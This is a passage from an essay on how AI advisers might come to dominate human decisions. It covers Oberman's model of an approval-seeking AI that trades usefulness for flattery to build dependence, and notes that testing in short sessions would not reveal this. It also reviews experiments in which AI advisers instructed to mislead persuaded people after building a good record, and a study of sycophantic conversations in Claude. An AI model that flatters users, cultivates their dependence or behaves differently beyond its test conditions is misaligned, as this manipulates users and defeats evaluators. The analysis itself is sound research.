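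MacAskill and Davidson also give the main argument against their view, which is that competition and users' instructions limit how much a model's character can matter. A company whose model annoys people loses customers, and a user who has made up their mind will ignore the model's objections. They reply that there may be only a few leading companies, which copy one another, and that people often ask for advice before they know what they want. History supports the second point, since Skelton and Hankey had the most influence on questions their prime ministers had not yet settled.

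### Answering or cultivating

Oberman gives a reason why an AI might set out to make people rely on it. The full version of the update rule lets the growth of reliance depend on the message the AI sends:

εₜ₊₁ = (1 − δ)εₜ + η(mₜ)(1 − εₜ)

Reliance (ε) and the rate at which it fades (δ) are as before. The new term, η(mₜ), is how much reliance the message in round t builds.

In each round the AI either answers or cultivates. An answer is as helpful as possible and builds no reliance, so its η is zero. A cultivating message is engaging or flattering but a little less useful, and its η is above zero. The AI's reward is the user's approval:

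r = q + αε

Here q is the approval the message earns by its content, and α measures how much more a reliant user approves of the same message. Cultivating lowers q by c in the current round but raises ε, which increases the approval the AI receives in later rounds. The AI discounts future approval by a factor of γ per round, so a γ close to 1 means it is patient.

In Oberman's example, α is 1, c is 0.1, η is 0.01, γ is 0.95 and reliance does not fade. If the user starts with no reliance, a cultivating message in the first round costs 0.1 and adds 0.01 to the approval in every later round. In a session of T rounds, those additions are worth

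0.01 × (0.95 + 0.95² + … + 0.95ᵀ⁻¹)

This is 0.097 in a session of 15 rounds, which is below the cost, and 0.102 in a session of 16, which is above it. An AI whose influence resets to zero after 15 rounds therefore never cultivates, but the same AI does if it has 16. With no limit on the session, under Oberman's formula, the AI cultivates for 64 rounds, until the user follows about 47% of its advice, and then goes back to plain answers.

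The numbers are invented, so the exact figure of 16 is not important. The example matters because a company that tested this AI only in short sessions would find nothing wrong with it. Oberman considers two remedies that work from outside the conversation. A cap on influence limits how much more control the user can lose, but the AI may continue to cultivate the user below the cap. Resetting the relationship often enough removes the AI's reason to cultivate the user, though a user who trusts the AI from the start can still follow it too readily. Neither remedy reverses decisions the user has already made.

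The model shows how an AI that seeks approval could gain control without lying, but it doesn't show that honest help accumulates power, because Oberman assumes that plain answers build no reliance. If the AI only answers, the user's reliance fades or stays the same. It grows only through messages that give up some usefulness to make the user more dependent, and an honest servant would not send those.

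It also leaves out the best way to use an adviser, which is to work out a better plan of one's own using the advice. Oberman's user either does what the message recommends or does what they would have done anyway.

### If accurate answers build reliance

The honest case needs a different assumption, which is that people rely more on an adviser who keeps being right. As an illustration only, let each accurate answer have an η of 0.02, and let δ be 0.005. Reliance then tends towards 0.02 ÷ (0.02 + 0.005) = 0.8. Starting from zero, its value after t rounds is

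εₜ = 0.8 × (1 − 0.975ᵗ)

Someone who asked for advice once a day would follow about 41% of it after 28 days and 74% after 100.

Mistakes would slow this down, provided the user noticed them. If one answer in fifty is wrong, and each mistake the user discovers halves their reliance, average reliance settles at about 0.57. Undiscovered mistakes have the same effect as accurate answers, so if the user never discovers any, reliance still approaches 0.8.

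Nobody has measured these rates for real advisers, but experiments have tested whether a good record makes people rely on an AI and whether they notice a bad record.

### Experiments on AI advice

Jones, Wong and colleagues ran four experiments in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026). Participants answered 30 two-choice questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with an adviser instructed to argue for a particular answer. The first four conversations gave the adviser a good or bad record, and the fifth tested how much that record mattered.

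In the third experiment, with 420 students, the fifth question was one the student had answered correctly, with 95% confidence on average. The AI argued for the wrong answer.

| Students who gave up their correct answer after a conversation | AI had been right four times | AI had been wrong four times |
|---|---|---|
| Told the right answer after each conversation | 67% | 21% |
| Not told | 38% | 48% |

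When the students learned the right answers, a good record made the AI far more persuasive. The AI gave four true answers and then a false one, roughly as Sobel's patient enemy does, and this worked on two students in three. Without that feedback, the record made no reliable difference, since the gap between 38% and 48% could easily be chance. Students who saw only a one-line hint from the AI were much harder to persuade, so the conversation itself also had an effect.

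The fourth experiment compared an AI with human advisers. Over all five conversations, the AI got people to adopt or keep its assigned answer 83% of the time, compared with 65% for the humans. On the last question, an AI that had always been right persuaded 90% of people, while one that had been right half the time persuaded 55%. For human advisers the figures were 51% and 45%, a gap too small to be sure of. But these humans were ordinary participants who often knew no more than the person they were advising, so they are a poor substitute for an adviser like Skelton.

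The AI's good record helped more to keep people's trust than to build it. People deferred to the AI in 83% of their first disagreements with it, before it had any record, and a run of correct answers raised that rate only slightly. Jones and colleagues found a clearer rise, from 74% to 90%, when they compared cases in which the AI was equally likely to be right, but they had not planned that test. My illustration's starting point of zero may therefore be too low for AI.

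The participants were also bad at spotting betrayal. In the first experiment, the AI had instructions to mislead people, but after it had been wrong four times, they thought honest error and deliberate misdirection were about equally likely. Kings turned away able men on much less evidence than these participants had.

An AI adviser's competence seems to matter, as the honest-service explanation requires. In the experiment in *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), between 38% and 44% of participants switched from approving to rejecting a proposal after talking to an AI. Of the kinds of trust measured, only trust in the AI's competence predicted who relied on it. However, Jones and colleagues found that flattery was the tactic most closely associated with success, so people may respond to both competence and flattery. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026) reviews earlier studies in which accuracy and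 past experience strongly affected reliance, and in which people with little feedback trusted an AI too much in some cases and too little in others.

People are more reluctant to use an AI adviser when it would act for them than when they would only consult it. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) offered 121 people a choice of three AI advisers. Participants rejected all three in 12% of choices for consultation, but in 38% when the adviser would act for them. However, the tasks were hypothetical, and even rulers who guarded their right to decide let ministers make most of the decisions.

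These experiments lasted minutes, so they can't show whether people lose the ability to manage alone. *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (2026) notes that even the longer studies mostly track trust and leave out independent judgement. One exception is a study of chess players, who improved or stagnated depending on how they used the AI's feedback. Mirsky and colleagues cite evidence that people who choose to use chatbots more are more dependent on them, but the dependence may cause the heavier use.

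Fading skill would matter even if the AI did nothing to encourage it. If the cabinet minister's unaided judgement fell from 50 to 30, the loss from giving up AI advice would rise from 60 to 80, even though the advice had not improved. Oberman leaves this effect out of the model and notes that neither caps nor resets would prevent it.

### What happens in real conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of lost control in 1.5 million conversations with the AI model Claude from one week in December 2025. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude. An AI classifier rated each conversation for its potential to give the user false beliefs, replace the user's values, or lead the user to act against their own values. On a four-level scale, its ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time.

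Severe cases were rare. According to Anthropic's summary, about 1 conversation in 1,300 had severe potential to distort beliefs, 1 in 2,100 to distort value judgements and 1 in 6,000 to distort actions. About 1 in 2,500 showed severe dependence on the AI. Moderate or severe potential appeared in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those on software. In some of the worst cases, people asked Claude to write every word of their messages to a romantic partner, then sent them.

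Much of this was not honest service. The most common way of distorting beliefs was to agree with whatever the user already thought, which is closer to what a flattering courtier does than to what Hankey did. Sharma and colleagues also saw only single conversations, so they could not follow one person's reliance over months. Their data would barely show the slow growth that the claim about honest advisers predicts.

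They found that users gave a thumbs-up more often to conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm than to other conversations. Approval fell below average when there were signs that users had acted against their own values, but stayed high when they had acted on false beliefs. A company that trains its model on immediate approval could therefore unintentionally reward the kind of message Oberman calls cultivating.

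The share of such conversations among those that users rated also rose between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues could not tell whether the rise came from changes in the AI, in its users or in which conversations users chose to rate.

### An adviser to the cabinet

The United Arab Emirates has given an AI a standing advisory role. *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils AI Cabinet adviser as new government season begins* (Al Amir, 2026) reported the launch in September 2026. The system is meant to support government decisions and speed up the study and implementation of projects, according to TAG 91.1's *UAE Cabinet adopts AI Advisor System to support decision-making*. Later that month, the Executive Council of Abu Dhabi, one of the seven emirates, held its first meeting with a platform of AI agents. The National's *Sheikh Khaled chairs first Abu Dhabi Executive Council meeting* (2026)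 reported that AI tools "shaped discussion" of important public programmes.

An adviser can hold an official role and speed up decisions without dominating. Emirati specialists quoted in Al Bayan's *خبراء إماراتيون* (2026) expect the Cabinet's AI adviser to make decision-making faster and more efficient, but decisions would also be faster if ministers stopped checking what they signed. Better evidence of dominance would be a record of what ministers preferred before they saw the AI's advice and what they decided afterwards. The government could keep such a record fairly cheaply, and it would be more informative than anything that survives from Wolsey's council.

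### What an AI adviser should do about dependence

Developers have said less about dependence than about lying. The constitution that Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026 accepts reliance that a person would endorse on reflection. For instance, someone who asks for code may not want to learn how to write it. In its summary of the Claude study, Anthropic acknowledges that its safeguards work mainly on single exchanges and may miss patterns that develop over time. It suggests studying users over longer periods and teaching them to recognise when they are handing over their judgement. It also warns that reducing flattery will not be enough, because many users ask the AI to decide for them and it does.

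*Desired behaviour for AI advising humans on important decisions* (2026), a set of draft rules from the research group Forethought, describes the AI as an adviser, "not a decision-maker". When a decision is unusually important, the AI should ask whether the person ought to make it so quickly, or alone. It should suggest options they have missed, say openly when it raises a concern of its own, and disagree when it has reason to. In one example, the head of an AI company asks whether to pause development after worrying test results, and the ideal reply suggests involving the board, outside auditors and people likely to disagree.

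These are good habits for an honest minister, and bringing in other people would stop the AI from becoming the only adviser. But Forethought's draft, which it calls very tentative, deals with one decision at a time and has no rule for a user who gradually stops questioning the advice.

### Would a rule against self-entrenchment be enough?

A rule against self-entrenchment would hold an AI to the same safeguards as a treasurer. The AI would have to keep records that a person or a rival model could use, warn people about anything only it can do, and get approval before building a system that nobody else could run.

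| How the adviser gains influence | Would a ban on lying and threats stop it? | Would a ban on self-entrenchment stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| It falsely tells the user that a rival model is unsafe | Yes | Yes |
| It keeps notes that no other adviser can read | No | Yes |
| It sends truthful but engaging messages to build dependence | No | Yes, if someone can detect the pattern |
| It gives good advice, and the user checks less | No | No |
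| The user loses the skill to decide alone | No | Only if the rule includes keeping the user in practice |

The rule would mostly make it easier to change advisers. If unreadable notes had raised the switching loss from 3 to 30, the rule could bring the total replacement loss back down from 33 to 6. It would do little about the gap between the AI's advice and the user's own judgement, because that gap is why the user asks for advice. An adviser could close the gap by giving worse advice, which would help nobody, or by teaching the user, which takes time the user may not want to spend.

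So the rule would help people leave a particular adviser much more than it would prevent advisers from becoming dominant. It would also have to bind the provider, which earns more if users stay and decides whether they can export their records. If the provider blocked exports, a model that carefully explained its work would be of limited help.

A duty to keep the user in practice could go further. The AI might ask for the user's own view before giving advice on, say, one important decision in ten, then tell them how it compared with the advice. Users would probably switch this off if they found it tiresome. A government could make it compulsory for ministers, just as airlines require pilots to practise flying by hand.

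### Is influence a harm if people give it freely?

One can object that none of this is a problem, because people follow good advice to get what they want, and a person who takes a doctor's advice has lost nothing worth keeping. Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, studied 51 daily chatbot users in depth and found that how people used AI depended on how much they felt it increased their ability to act. Sharma and colleagues agree that deference and lost skills are not harmful in themselves. Someone who can no longer navigate by the stars can get where they want to go just as well with satellite navigation.

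Oberman answers this with the example of an AI that always recommends what the user would have done anyway. The user loses nothing by following it. But if they follow it 80% of the time and it later starts giving harmful advice, they can be sure of getting their own way in only 20% of decisions. Oberman writes that "Kindness does not restore the guarantee". Oberman is measuring power by the worst the adviser could do, which is too strict for choosing a restaurant but reasonable for a government deciding whether to go to war.

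The objection is also weaker when people have little choice. Jan Kulveit and colleagues argued in 2025 that AI could gradually displace people from the economy, culture and other systems that now depend on them, leaving people less able to make those systems serve human values. They call this gradual disempowerment. Sharma and colleagues add that teams of people and AI may outcompete people working alone, even if the teams' decisions reflect their members' values less well. A minister who thought everything through could then lose to one who signed what the AI drafted. The citizens they governed would have had no say in how much either minister relied on AI, even though both ministers chose freely.

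The objection is mostly right for one person with other sources of advice. Mackenzie King did himself little harm by giving Skelton a great deal of influence, because he could take it back, as he did when he ignored Skelton's advice about the war in 1939. A prime minister who had let an AI write every brief for ten years could also ignore its advice, but might not know what to do instead.
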